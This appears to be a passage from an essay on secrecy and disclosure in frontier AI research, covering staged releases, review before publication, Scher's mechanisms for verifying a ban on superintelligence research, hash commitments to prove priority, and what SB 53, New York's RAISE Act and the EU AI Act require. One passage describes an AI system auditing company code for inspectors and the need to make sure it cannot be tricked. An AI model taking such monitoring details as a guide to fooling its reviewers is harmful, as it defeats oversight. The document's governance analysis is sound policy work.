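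Companies already release some abilities in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI decided in September to release its Astra model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. A laboratory can revoke a tester's access to a model, but it can't take back what someone has learned from a secret paper, so it has to choose the paper's readers more carefully.

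*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research papers and a procedure for deciding disputes about dangerous information. The system is meant to protect both hazardous ideas and trade secrets, so it could cover the ingredients of AI methods as well as safety results.

Navaie's pilot study gives some reason to doubt a common argument for openness, that published work gets checked. None of the ten alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. Still, a secret paper that two qualified people read closely and try to refute may be better checked than a public one that nobody tries to reproduce.

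### Review before publication

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers review before publication as part of a much stricter system. Scher, who works at MIRI, asks how governments could check compliance with an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban some research and monitor some research that remained legal. Scher's 28 mechanisms include advance review of research plans and review of papers before publication.

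Gregory Breit's committee did something similar for fission in 1940, but physicists joined it voluntarily. Scher assumes a treaty backed by laws, which would also stop a company from secretly using a banned method. Reviewing papers alone would not, because a laboratory that never meant to publish the researcher's idea could withhold the paper and still use the idea to train the model.

Reviewers have to see an idea to judge it, so a single office could end up with the most dangerous ideas in the field. Another of Scher's mechanisms reduces this problem by having an AI system read a company's code and report only what human inspectors need to know. For example, it could report that the code contains a new training algorithm without showing them the algorithm. Scher notes that inspectors would have to make sure the system reviewed all the code, did the job well and could not be tricked.

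Small experiments would be very hard to catch. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight advanced AI chips for each of about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody can reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so a researcher who wanted to be sure an idea worked at scale would eventually need more chips, and authorities would be more likely to notice.

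Scher deliberately does not specify which research to ban. A public list of forbidden methods would reveal secrets, as would the researcher's campaign for a specific ban. If the list were secret, researchers could not reliably obey it. A ban on a broad category, such as all new training algorithms, would reveal less but also stop a lot of harmless work.

### Proving later what one knew earlier

The researcher can also use a cryptographic hash, the short code described earlier, to prove later that she had the idea. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

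A short secret is easy to guess. If her text says only which two of 200 techniques to combine, a rival can calculate the codes for all 19,900 pairs in well under a second and see which one matches. She should therefore add a long random string to the text before calculating the code, and keep the string until she reveals both. She also needs to publish the code somewhere that reliably records the date.

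The number of codes she published matters, because someone could fake a correct prediction by publishing a code for each of the 64 possible combinations of answers to six yes-or-no questions, then revealing only the correct one. The simplest protection is to keep a public list of every code and promise to reveal what they all contain by a certain date.

A hash shows that a researcher had an idea by a certain day, but not that the idea works. It can also reduce what she loses by staying silent, because it protects her claim to priority, much as Breit's promise of the original dates did for young physicists. The joint statement on cryptography contains no such hash. If OpenAI and Anthropic published a hash of their full findings now, they could later prove what they knew in December 2026, but not when they discovered it.

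### What the law makes companies disclose

The main laws on frontier AI deal mostly with risks and incidents. They treat training methods quite differently.

| Law | Companies tell the public | Companies tell officials | Training methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | No duty to disclose them |
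| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Their safety framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No duty to disclose them |
| The EU AI Act | A summary of the data they trained on | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Officials can ask for a description |

(The heaviest duties in the two American laws apply only to large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million.)

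Under SB 53, a company may also remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety from the documents it publishes. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This lets companies treat protective and commercial secrecy the same way, but they at least have to give a reason.

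A company can comply with such a law while revealing little about how it really works. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports Calvin's complaint that the legal version contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Anthropic has itself called for stronger rules. It proposed that the largest developers publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These duties also concern risks and safety practices, so a company could meet them without publishing any training methods.

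The EU AI Act is the only one of the three that clearly covers ingredients. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market must document how they trained it, their main design choices and the computing power they used. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation but must keep trade secrets confidential. A general description could still leave out the detail that makes a method work, and the duty may not cover methods used only in unreleased models.

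If the researcher's employer used her two techniques in a model it sold in Europe, officials in Brussels could therefore learn something about them, while the public and rival laboratories would not. None of these laws would require her to reveal the techniques if she had never told anyone about them. SB 53 protects certain employees who work on safety when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not when they report it to METR.
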